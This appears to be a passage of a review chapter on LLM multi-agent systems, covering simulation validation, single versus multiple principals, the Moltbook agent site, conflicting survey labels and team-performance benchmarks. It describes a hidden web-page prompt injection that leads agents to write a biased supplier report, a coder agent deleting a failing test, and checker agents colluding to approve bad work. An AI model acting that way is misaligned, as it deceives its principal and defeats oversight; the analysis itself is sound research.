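Numerical comparisons can also reveal faults in a simulation that broadly resembles human behaviour. In one simulation of Reddit, agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. Checking only whether herd behaviour occurred would have missed this difference.

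Cost partly explains why researchers run so few checks. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simulation with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps, would have cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, with ten repeats of each, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, one run would have cost $100. Their review gives a cost of half a million dollars for the full set, but 1,000 runs at $100 each would cost $100,000.

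The review's preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), was more pessimistic than the published version. It described validation as "poorly addressed", while in the published version Larooij and Törnberg see progress because about half the papers made some objective comparison with outside evidence. Both versions report the same main counts, so what changed is the interpretation. In the published version, they also suggest using these simulations to develop early ideas, which requires less accuracy than predicting a policy's effects.

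Later work has shown how much results from a single untested setup can mislead. Ye and colleagues had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They wrote the same personality description for an agent as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only one point.

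The 76-point shift is the largest that Ye and colleagues found, so it does not represent a typical simulation. It shows that repeating one setup is not enough, since 30 runs with a single format would not have revealed the problem. They propose that stronger claims require more extensive checks, with the strictest for simulations that evaluate policies. Their experiment tests whether results are stable, but not which format, if any, makes agents behave like people.

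Other researchers compare simulated participants with real ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a test in which Cui and colleagues reran 156 published experiments with language models as participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. These are the highest figures and may come from different models. If one model had both rates, it would find an effect about equally often whether or not the human study had, so its positive results would be almost worthless as evidence of effects in people.

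Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses a sample of real people to correct a larger set of simulated answers, for research that needs firm conclusions. Suppose 10,000 simulated residents show 70% support for a policy. Researchers also survey 500 real residents, and 60% support it, while simulated versions of the same 500 show 68%. The simulation overstates support by eight points in this sample, so a simple correction lowers the estimate from 70% to 62%.

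This method does not transfer easily to a simulated society. Hullman and colleagues assume that each answer is independent of the others, but agents in a society influence each other. A city also cannot observe how its residents would behave under a rule it has never tried, so it may have no human data for the correction.

Several projects are now designed to compare agents with people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs published experiments, runs them on agents, and finds that current agents still do not match human behaviour. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) responds to Larooij and Törnberg's criticism by comparing simulated comments with what the actual users did. Both are better tests than asking whether an agent seems believable, but a model that predicts one user's comment well could still misjudge how an argument spreads through a network.

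*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a simulation of polarization, comes closer to what Larooij and Törnberg ask for. It averages its results over repeated runs, reports how much they vary, and includes a version whose agents match statistics from a real population. It releases the code and the results of each run, so others can recompute its figures. Matching a population's characteristics makes the starting point more realistic, but researchers still have to check whether the agents change each other's opinions as people do.

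## Open and closed systems, and the number of principals

Nearly all the software teams and simulated towns described so far have one developer, who chose every agent and wrote its instructions. Other systems bring together agents that act for different people, such as a buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *principal* as the person, group or other body it acts for. Whether a system has one principal or several affects how far its designer can count on the agents to cooperate.

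In a *closed system*, one party chooses and configures all the agents. In an *open system*, agents built or owned by different parties can enter and leave. The distinction is older than language models. Horling and Lesser's "society", for example, is an open system.

Some systems are neither open nor closed. For example, three companies might each supply one agent to a joint project under a contract that lets no others join. This system is not open, because its membership is fixed, and not closed, because no single party configured all three agents. Such cases arise because the definition of "open" covers both who may enter and who owns the agents, and these can vary separately.

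### Four properties of open systems

Descriptions of open systems often combine four properties: free entry, several principals, shared protocols and conflicting goals. Each can occur without the other three.

| Property | Meaning | A case with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry | Agents can join and leave a running system without anyone selecting them | A researcher's idle computers each start an agent, which joins a pool that sorts the researcher's photographs |
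| Several principals | The agents act for different people or organizations | Two towns on one river each supply an agent to a fixed pair that forecasts floods, and a contractor's private script connects them |
| Shared protocols | The agents communicate through a public standard | A company's report-writing agent uses A2A to send text to the company's own translation agent |
| Conflicting goals | Progress towards one agent's goal hinders another's | One developer runs every player in a game of Werewolf |

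Treating the four as one property leads to wrong conclusions. For example, a company that uses A2A internally may never deal with an outside agent. An experiment with Werewolf can show how models behave when their instructions conflict, but not how often agents with different owners would deceive each other in a real market.

The properties tend to occur together. A stranger's agent can hardly join a system whose messages it cannot read, and each additional principal makes conflicting goals more likely.

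### The single-principal assumption in surveys

Under the general definition in Tran and colleagues, a designer can divide the collective goal among the agents, which requires someone who has the whole goal and can assign its parts. Their formula for cooperation, the union of the agents' objectives, also fits several principals with compatible aims, such as the two towns. It does not fit a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one, because no deal can fully satisfy both.

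Their separate formula for competition can include the buyer and the seller, but it has no term for whom an agent serves. It would give the same description to two simulated restaurants run by one researcher and to two agents that represent rival restaurant owners.

Tran and colleagues also assume that the agents share common ground, meaning they can all understand the interface. In their example, every agent uses English and stays on topic. A developer who writes all the prompts can arrange this, but an outsider's agent may go off topic on purpose to advertise something. An agent can also meet the condition and still lie about its stock or budget. The survey does acknowledge that agents may interpret a shared objective differently, and mentions a book-marketplace application in which agents sent messages to themselves while posing as clients.

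Sander and colleagues define a multi-agent system by its common goal. This is an odd choice for a taxonomy of protocols that connect agents from different developers, since a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might not count as a multi-agent system. Neither the taxonomy's five dimensions nor the three that Sander and colleagues considered and rejected cover ownership.

None of the other surveys from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far has an axis for ownership either. Their categories can show that a system is decentralized or competitive, but not whether its agents answer to one company or many.

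### Whether one principal makes cooperation a safe assumption

The argument for assuming cooperation in a closed system is that one party configures all the agents and gives them the same goal, which each agent pursues as intended and no outsider can change. Agents with the same goal have no reason to work against each other, so they will coordinate. The designer can therefore rely on cooperation and do without defences against hostile agents.

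In a closed system, by definition, one party configures all the agents. Giving the agents the same goal is also easier than it would be with people. Hammond and colleagues note that two players on a sports team both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. A developer can leave such personal goals out of an agent's instructions. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect agents with common interests to arise most often where a single principal deploys several agents.

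Agents given identically worded instructions can still have conflicting goals. Suppose a developer tells each of two coding agents to "get your version accepted", and the company will accept only one version. Hammond and colleagues call such objectives symmetric and distinguish them from common interests, where the agents prefer the same outcomes. The developer could create a common interest by telling both agents to get the better version accepted, whichever of them wrote it.

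An agent may also misread its goal. Suppose the developer of the Gomoku game tells the coder and the tester to make sure all tests pass. The tester takes this to mean that the game must work, so it adds a test for diagonal wins. The coder takes it literally and deletes the test because the game fails it. The tester restores it, and the coder deletes it again. The two agents work against each other even though they have the same principal and instruction. The developer can reword the instruction or take away the coder's permission to delete tests. This is easier than with two owners, who would first have to agree on the change.

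Agents that understand a common goal may still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues tested two GPT-3.5 models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on driving rules from the United States, which required it to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which required it to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Both models were supposed to let the vehicle through, so the failures did not come from conflicting goals. The experiment used old models and rules that were bound to clash, so its failure rate would not apply to other systems.

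Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as models improve. Agents with the same goal can usually avoid it by talking, because one can announce what it will do and the others gain nothing by ignoring it. The risk remains when agents have no time to talk, as when driving, or when communication takes too many resources.

The least safe assumption is that outsiders cannot change what the agents pursue. Suppose a company uses three of its own agents, a searcher, an analyst and a writer, to compare suppliers. One supplier hides a sentence on its web page telling any AI reader to recommend the supplier and leave out its rivals' prices. The searcher copies the sentence into its notes, the analyst follows it, and the writer produces a biased report. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read.

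No new agent has joined the company's system, and the company is still the only principal. The three agents cooperate well, but they are acting on the supplier's behalf. A system that is closed to outside agents can therefore still be open to outside text. The company needs to treat the searcher's notes as untrusted even though it built the searcher.

A weaker form of the argument still holds in these cases. With one principal, no agent has an owner who benefits from another agent's failure, and one party can correct all the instructions. This makes cooperation a reasonable starting point for a design, but does not justify leaving out checks between the agents.

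### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

When a system has several principals whose interests differ, its agents can cause trouble even if each serves its own user faithfully. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many people use such an assistant, nobody can find a table.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents' objectives are and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

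- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to achieve it together, as in the driving experiment.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

They define conflict more broadly than everyday usage does, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. In the negotiation described earlier, the deal worth 3 points to the buyer and 2 to the seller is a conflict, even if the talks were polite, because another deal was worth 8 to the buyer and 9 to the seller. The deal worth 11 to the buyer and nothing to the seller is not a conflict, because any change that helped the seller would leave the buyer worse off. The definition therefore covers waste but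 not unfairness, so a principal could do badly in a deal that counts as a success.

To show that conflict is a practical risk, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the fifteen models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Because GovSim is a benchmark and not a real fishery, this is evidence about agents with competing incentives rather than agents with separate owners.

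Hammond and colleagues draw their evidence on collusion from real firms, not from language models. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and adoption reportedly raised margins by 28% where two sellers competed. Such software can learn, without any developer intending it, that keeping prices high is profitable.

All three failures can occur with a single principal. A developer who asks one agent to check another's work wants the checker to stay independent. If the two agents cooperate to get bad work approved, they are colluding against their own principal. Hammond and colleagues warn that several AI safety methods depend on agents not cooperating in this way. Their classification therefore records the agents' objectives, and a survey that adopted it would still need a separate entry for who owns the agents.

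### Markets between agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use two properties, origin and boundary, to classify markets in which agents trade on behalf of different users and organizations. A market's origin is *intentional* if someone designs it, for instance to test agents safely, and *emergent* if it develops as people adopt agents. Its boundary is *permeable* to the extent that events in the market and in the human economy affect each other. They expect the current course to lead to an emergent and highly permeable economy, in which a crash among trading agents could cause widespread financial harm.

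Permeability is different from openness. A play-money test market may admit anyone's agents and still have little effect outside, while a bank's closed team of trading agents may move real prices. A safety reviewer needs to know both who can enter a system and what its agents can affect.

In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same accommodation for different users on the same date. One assistant gives way in exchange for a payment in virtual currency from the other, which it can then spend on a request that matters more to its user. The users' wishes conflict, but the exchange may leave both better off.

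Such a market could favour people with more money or more capable agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of virtual currency. They would judge the result by whether any user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They admit that a better agent might still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Nobody has yet tested this design at scale.

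Equal shares also depend on an accurate count of the users. If anyone can register agents, one person could create a thousand identities and collect a thousand shares, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. Tomašev and colleagues propose a credential, based for example on an iris scan or other people's vouching, to show that each account belongs to a different human.

### Moltbook, an open system in 2026

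Principals are hard to count on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments and votes. Many participants run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. An agent registers with a single request, and its owner confirms it by email and with a post on the social network X. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from about 120,000 agents over 40 days.

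There are therefore few barriers to entry, and the agents share one interface, but they interact little. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. About 91% of authors never commented in their own threads. A language classifier found no argumentative connection in 65% of comment-to-post pairs and disagreement in only 0.01%. The owners' goals may still conflict, since two agents can promote rival products without replying to each other.

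Researchers disagree about how many principals Moltbook has. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agent profiles to 106,916 accounts on X, and 99.99% of these accounts had exactly one agent. They conclude that it has no bot farms (large groups of accounts under one operator). But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

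The two counts cover different agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents posted or commented during its observation period. Large batches of idle agents would raise Wiz's average but might not be among the profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied.

Their own figure is also uncertain, because one person can have several X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had no description and only the default picture, as one might expect if someone created them just to register agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four Moltbook accounts had produced 32% of all comments in a two-week sample, with timing coordinated to less than a second. The claim that there were no bot farms is therefore too strong, and the number of principals remains unknown.

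The site also influences what the agents do. Agents that run on OpenClaw fetch an instruction file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry out its steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. When the site limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Daily posts fell by 48% after the site redesigned the recurring instructions. Soft advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

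These comparisons have no control group. Nearly three times as many agents joined in the week after the new limits as in the week before, so a change in the kind of newcomer may explain part of the fall. Still, the first-day drop is large and matches what the new rules restricted, which suggests that one party can quickly change the behaviour of agents that belong to thousands of others.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners also instruct their agents, through configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent on Moltbook may therefore follow both its owner and the site, and it also reads posts from strangers, so at least three sources of text could direct it even though it has one owner. Li cites an analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the site's content.

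Some posts may not come from an agent's own decisions. Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people prompt by measuring how regularly they posted. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by its average, and classified agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were classified as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

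Irregular timing is doubtful evidence of human involvement, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, but many of these acted less than a minute apart, which suggests automated bursts. Li's figures may therefore count some automated accounts as human-influenced. The comparison is inexact because Li used only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also included comments.

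*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) is more cautious and states that its data cannot show whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) also warns that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents. The agents' instructions would help settle this, but *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outside observers cannot see them. A survey could record Moltbook's entry rules and shared interface from public information, but it would need reliable ownership records and the agents' prompts to record its principals and their goals.

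## Whether surveys give the same system the same label

It is easier to check how a system is organized than who owns its agents, because the papers that introduced the well-known systems describe which agents exchange messages. Several surveys classify the same systems, so a reader can compare their labels.

The table below covers six of the seven projects from 2023 that the surveys drew on most. Four columns come from surveys. The fifth comes from *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an experimental paper on agents that hide malicious intentions. Its background section names one example for each of three structures. The labels from Luo and colleagues come from the diagram of their taxonomy. A dash means that the source's table, diagram or examples give the system no structure label.

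| System | Guo and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Arunkumar and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Layered | Hierarchical in the table, decentralized in the text | – | Chain | Centralized |
| MetaGPT | Layered, with a shared message pool | Decentralized | Centralized | Chain | – |
| CAMEL | – | Hierarchical | Decentralized | One-to-one mesh | Layered |
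| AgentVerse | – | Decentralized in the table, hierarchical in the text | – | – | – |
| AutoGen | – | – | Decentralized | Star or mesh | – |
| Generative Agents | – | Decentralized | Decentralized | Mesh | Decentralized |

The labels vary further in two other surveys. Yan and colleagues call ChatDev hierarchical, MetaGPT a team and Generative Agents a society. Zhu and colleagues class AutoGen's group-chat manager as centralized.

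Some of these differences are only a matter of vocabulary. "Layered" and "hierarchical" mean nearly the same in the first two columns, a star is a centralized system drawn as a graph, and Arunkumar and colleagues describe a mesh as the more decentralized pattern. Most of the conflicts remain after the terms are translated. ChatDev and MetaGPT are each still labeled centralized, decentralized or hierarchical, depending on the source. CAMEL is hierarchical in two sources and decentralized in two. Only Generative Agents has the same label in every column that labels it, and its developers left the structure to the agents.

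### Conflicts within one survey

Two surveys may label a system differently because they define the labels differently. This cannot explain why one survey gives a system two labels, as Tran and colleagues do several times.

The survey refers to "four main classes" of structure but lists only three: centralized, decentralized and distributed, and hierarchical. The missing class may be "distributed", which the abstract lists as a separate structure, or a leftover from the four structures in Guo and colleagues' scheme. The survey doesn't make clear which.

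The summary table puts ChatDev in the hierarchical row as an example of code generation, but the text describes it next to MetaGPT in the section on decentralized structures. AgentVerse is in the table's decentralized row, but the section on hierarchical structures describes how its agents worked out where to build a hydrogen storage station. Each system is also cited in the section that matches its table row, but only in a string of references, with no description of how it is organized.

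The table also lists Du and colleagues' debate in both the decentralized and hierarchical rows, each time as an example of reasoning. It puts a 2024 system by Jeyakumar and colleagues in the decentralized row, but the survey later describes that system as having an orchestrator, which turns a request into a graph of tasks, and a "delegator", which combines the results. By the table's definitions, the system seems to belong in the centralized row.

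These are probably editing slips. The table identifies papers only by reference number, so it is easy to misplace an entry without noticing. The authors' university repository still offers the January 2025 file as the published version, which suggests no corrected edition has replaced it. Anyone who cites the survey for ChatDev's structure should therefore say whether the label comes from the table or the text.

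Arunkumar and colleagues label individual systems more consistently, though AutoGen is a star in their diagram and "star or mesh" in their table. But in their paper, "swarm" could mean any of three structures. They introduce it as another name for a mesh, then use "Software Swarms" as the heading for MetaGPT and ChatDev, which they classify as chains. Their table lists OpenAI's Swarm toolkit as a star.

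### Where the differences come from

ChatDev's label can depend on which part of the system a survey classifies. The whole job is a sequence of phases, which makes it a chain. Within a phase, two agents discuss each subtask directly, which looks like peer-to-peer communication. "Layered" is also understandable, because the roles resemble the ranks of a company, and Guo and colleagues give "CTO, programmer" as ChatDev's example profiles. None of the surveys specifies which part its label describes.

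With MetaGPT, the surveys differ more in which relation between the roles they describe. "Chain" refers to the order in which the roles hand over documents, "shared message pool" to where they post them, and "team" to their specialized jobs. "Centralized" is the hardest label to defend. Luo and colleagues define it by a controller that allocates tasks and integrates decisions, but no single role in MetaGPT's fixed sequence does both. They may be treating the fixed procedure as the controller, but that procedure is part of the script, and by that standard nearly every scripted system would be centralized.

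Surveys could also label a system differently because they cite different versions of it, but there is little sign that this matters here. Guo and colleagues cite the 2023 papers on ChatDev and MetaGPT, while Tran and colleagues cite the 2024 conference versions. This difference cannot explain the conflict over ChatDev within the later survey, whose table and text cite the same paper. AutoGen is a better example of the problem because it is a toolkit, so "star or mesh" describes it fairly and a single label would cover only one way of using it.

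At least one label seems to rest on a mistaken description. Xie and colleagues call ChatDev centralized because, in their account, one agent assigns tasks to the others and combines their outputs. Such a system would be centralized, but ChatDev's own paper describes a series of two-agent conversations with no such coordinator. The error doesn't affect the experiments by Xie and colleagues, who built their own centralized, decentralized and layered systems and mention ChatDev only as background. It could still mislead later authors who reuse the label without checking it.

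Some definitions pass from one survey to another. Tran and colleagues define hierarchical structure with the same sentence Guo and colleagues use for layered structure, except that "roles" has become "functions". The sentence still begins with "Layered communication", though its heading calls the structure hierarchical. Both surveys then use DyLAN as an example and describe its features in almost identical terms. The later survey lists the earlier one in its references but does not cite it at these points.

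The remark that decentralized structures are common in simulated worlds also appears in both surveys. In Guo and colleagues' table, every simulation with a structure label is decentralized. But the decentralized row of Tran and colleagues' table lists question answering, decision-making, reasoning, code generation and storyboards, and no simulations. Tran and colleagues seem to have taken the remark from Guo and colleagues along with the definition.

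Copying makes agreement between surveys less informative. If two surveys define "layered" in the same words, a reader may conclude that two groups of researchers arrived at the concept independently, when one group probably took it from the other. Despite the shared wording, the earlier survey classifies MetaGPT as layered and the later one classifies it as decentralized, so the definition leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever applies it.

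Surveys sometimes cite an earlier survey for a classification that differs from the one it contains. Arunkumar and colleagues say they follow Tran and colleagues in grouping structures into chains, stars and meshes, but the cited survey's classes are centralized, decentralized and hierarchical. Its centralized class is a star and its decentralized class is close to a mesh. It treats chains as a way of ordering several channels, so a reader who follows the citation will not find a chain defined as a class of structure.

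### The two-agent case

CAMEL's labels conflict, and a better definition of the graph could not fix this. Its main dialogue has only two agents, the "AI user" and the "AI assistant". There is only one way to connect two agents, so a star, a chain, a tree and a complete graph are all the same graph.

| Agents | Links in a star, chain or tree | Links in a complete graph | Structures with the same graph |
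|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | All four |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Star, chain and tree |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | Every tree is either a star or a chain |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | A tree can differ from the other three |

A system therefore needs at least five agents for all four structures to differ. Many well-known systems have about five or fewer. MetaGPT has five roles, Du and colleagues' main experiments used three copies of a model, and a ChatDev conversation has two participants.

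CAMEL also has an agent that turns the person's rough idea into a specific task before the dialogue starts. Including this agent in the graph does little to settle which label fits. If it passes the task only to the AI user, the three agents form a chain, which is also a star with the AI user at its center. If it passes the task to both the AI user and the AI assistant, the three agents form a complete graph.

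The surveys' labels for CAMEL must therefore depend on something besides the links. Arunkumar and colleagues call its roles symmetric and say that it can drift into unproductive loops because it has no central decision maker. Xie and colleagues call it layered because they emphasize the difference between the user and assistant roles. Tran and colleagues use CAMEL to illustrate a hierarchical structure in their diagram.

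The second view describes authority more accurately. Both roles can send messages, but only the AI user can assign work or end it. Unproductive loops can still occur because the AI user may fail to end the work.

"Hierarchical" is still a doubtful label for CAMEL's dialogue. The stricter rule suggested earlier reserves the word for systems where some agent both receives and gives orders, which requires at least three agents. Under that rule, CAMEL's two-agent dialogue would be a centralized system with one worker, and "centralized" is the only main label that none of these sources gives it. A short description, such as "two agents, one instructs and ends the task", avoids the problem.

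### Several labels for one system

Conflicting labels are not necessarily mistakes. Tran and colleagues classify the channels between agents, and a system with several channels can have several structures. A defender of the surveys could argue that AgentVerse belongs under both "decentralized" and "hierarchical", just as a university has both committees and line managers, and that asking for one label per system misunderstands the scheme.

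The argument works well for AgentVerse. Its agents sometimes merge proposals as equals and sometimes leave the revision to one solver, so a label describing either arrangement would be correct. The table below applies the same test to the other conflicts.

| Conflict | Does classifying channels remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse: decentralized or hierarchical | Yes | It has two ways of reaching a decision |
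| MetaGPT: layered or shared message pool | Yes | One label gives the order of work and the other the medium |
| AutoGen: star or mesh | Yes, if the survey names the configuration | Developers can build either |
| ChatDev: chain or decentralized | Yes | The phases form a chain and each conversation is between two agents |
| ChatDev: centralized | No | Its paper describes no channel with one coordinator and several workers |
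| MetaGPT: centralized or decentralized | No | No role has the controller's job |
| CAMEL: hierarchical or decentralized | No | Both labels describe the same dialogue |
| Du and colleagues' debate: decentralized or hierarchical | No | All the copies have the same links and the same role |

The argument thus removes about half of the conflicts, but Tran and colleagues do not apply it in their own table. If they had classified channels, systems with several kinds of channel would be in several rows. The only paper in two rows is Du and colleagues' paper on debate, a system whose channels are all alike. AgentVerse is in one row, though it could reasonably be in two.

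A survey that gives a system two labels must also explain how they relate. Guo and colleagues label several systems "centralized, decentralized" without doing so. One is a 2023 study of planning for groups of robots, which tested a centralized framework, a decentralized one and two hybrids separately, so the labels refer to alternatives. Another is a debate with a proponent, an opponent and a judge. Both labels could apply to it at once, since the debaters argue with each other and the judge stands at the center. The table entries look the same, but a reader who wanted to know what happens when the central agent fails would need to tell the two cases apart. Losing the judge affects every run of the debate, whereas losing a central planner affects the centralized robot framework and perhaps the hybrids, but not the decentralized one.

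The more labels a survey allows for each system, the less each one excludes. If a survey marked ChatDev as centralized, decentralized and hierarchical, no one could prove the entry wrong, but a developer would learn nothing from it about how to build ChatDev. The labels become informative again if the survey states which channel each one describes, for example "between phases: chain" and "within a subtask: two agents, one instructs".

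### Agreement between coders

Researchers in other fields often test a classification by having two people apply it separately to the same items. None of the tables and diagrams compared here comes with such a test. Tran and colleagues say they derived the components of their framework from a systematic analysis, but they do not mention independent coders. It is therefore unclear whether a second person with the same definitions and papers would have filled in the same cells.

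The usual measure for two coders is *Cohen's kappa*, which compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items to which both coders give the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each coder kept using the labels at the same rates but assigned them without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

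The correction for chance matters when one label is very common, as "decentralized" is among simulations. Suppose two coders classify 100 simulations. Each calls 90 of them decentralized and 10 centralized, and they agree on 82. Two coders who used the labels at these rates without looking at the systems would also agree on 82%, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0, and the coders' agreement is no evidence that they can tell the two kinds of simulation apart.

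The surveys by Tran et al. and Luo et al. each give a single label to at least seven of the same systems, which is enough for a rough calculation of how often their published labels agree.

| System | Tran and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Blender | Centralized | Centralized |
| AutoAct | Centralized | Centralized |
| Meta-Prompting | Centralized | Centralized |
| MedAgents | Decentralized | Decentralized |
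| Generative Agents | Decentralized | Decentralized |
| MetaGPT | Decentralized | Centralized |
| CAMEL | Hierarchical | Decentralized |

The two surveys agree on five of the seven systems, or 71%. The first labels three systems "centralized", three "decentralized" and one "hierarchical", and the second labels four "centralized" and three "decentralized". Agreement expected by chance is therefore (3 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 0)/49, or 43%, and kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and full agreement.

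This figure is only an illustration. The second survey has no separate hierarchical category, so it could not have matched the first on CAMEL. Leaving CAMEL out raises kappa to 0.67, which shows that seven systems are too few to establish much. A proper test would also give both coders the same definitions, but the surveys used different ones.

The first table may understate how often the surveys agree, because its six famous systems are unusually hard to classify. The list shows more agreement on simpler systems. LLM-Blender, for example, has an obvious center because it collects answers from several models, ranks them and combines the best. Labels may be fairly dependable for systems of this kind and much less so for ChatDev or CAMEL, but confirming this would take a larger sample.

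In a useful test, two coders would read the same version of each paper and record the communication structure, the decision structure and each agent's authority as separate items. Each item would have its own kappa. If the coders agreed on who can message whom but not on who can overrule whom, either the definition of authority or the papers' descriptions of it would need to be clearer. The coders would also have to agree in advance on what to classify. If one labeled ChatDev's phases and the other labeled its conversations, they would disagree even if both read the paper correctly.

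High agreement would show that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the labels are right. For example, two coders who relied on Xie and colleagues' description of ChatDev would both label it centralized. Coders should therefore work from each system's own paper or, better, its code.

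## Whether the organization label predicts performance

Even if two coders agree that a system is centralized, a developer needs to know whether centralized systems perform better. The label might predict performance across all tasks and models, which would let a developer choose an organization before knowing the task, or only for a given type of task and a given model. The most detailed evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran the same models on the same tasks under different organizations.

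### Five organizations on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. Each team had three working agents, and the centralized and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under each of the five organizations on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A 2026 revision adds two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. Within a benchmark, every configuration has the same tools and task instructions.

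| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combining information from several websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
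| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in public code | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 81% gain on Finance Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The last two rows are averages over the nine models in the paper's detailed results, which cover only 20 tasks per benchmark.

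The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%. The first version gave −3.5%, but the minus sign looks like a mistake, because the confidence interval (−18.6% to +25.7%) centers on about +3.5% and the individual results average slightly above zero. In both versions, results ranged from +80.8% for centralized teams on financial analysis to −70.0% for independent teams on crafting.

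Kim and colleagues attribute this contrast to whether a task divides into parts. On a financial question, one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third the competition, and they need each other's findings only at the end. In PlanCraft, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. A wooden pickaxe, for example, needs planks and sticks, and sticks are made from planks. If one agent turns the last planks into sticks while another plans to use those planks for the head, the second agent's plan fails. A single agent doesn't have this problem because it sees the inventory change after each step.

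The explanation fits PlanCraft better than Finance Agent. Independent agents do not divide a task or talk to each other, yet they gained 57% on Finance Agent, about seven tenths of the centralized teams' gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining several attempts, and the orchestrator can account for only the rest.

The paper's general score for task complexity would not have predicted the contrast, because Finance Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to an appendix, teams stop helping above a score of about 0.40, but Finance Agent is just above that and had by far the largest gains. SWE-bench Verified scores only 0.255, yet all four team designs did worse on it than a single agent. The score is also partly circular, because one of its inputs is how much worse teams performed on the benchmark.

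The effect of a label also depends on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a centralized team raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Each score is based on 20 tasks and has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable. On Finance Agent, centralized teams helped models from all three companies, but the gain ranged from about 70% for OpenAI's to 164% for Google's.

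### How equal the budgets were

A team can beat a single agent just by doing more computation. Kim and colleagues say they controlled for this by matching total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but the match is hard to confirm from the paper's other figures. The single agent had a limit of 10 steps, while the workers in a centralized team could take 45 between them (three agents, up to five rounds, three steps per round). The reported successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that decentralized teams used about 2.9 times as many tokens as a single agent, and hybrid teams about 4.8 times as many. The budget may have covered the agents' own reasoning but not the messages they read.

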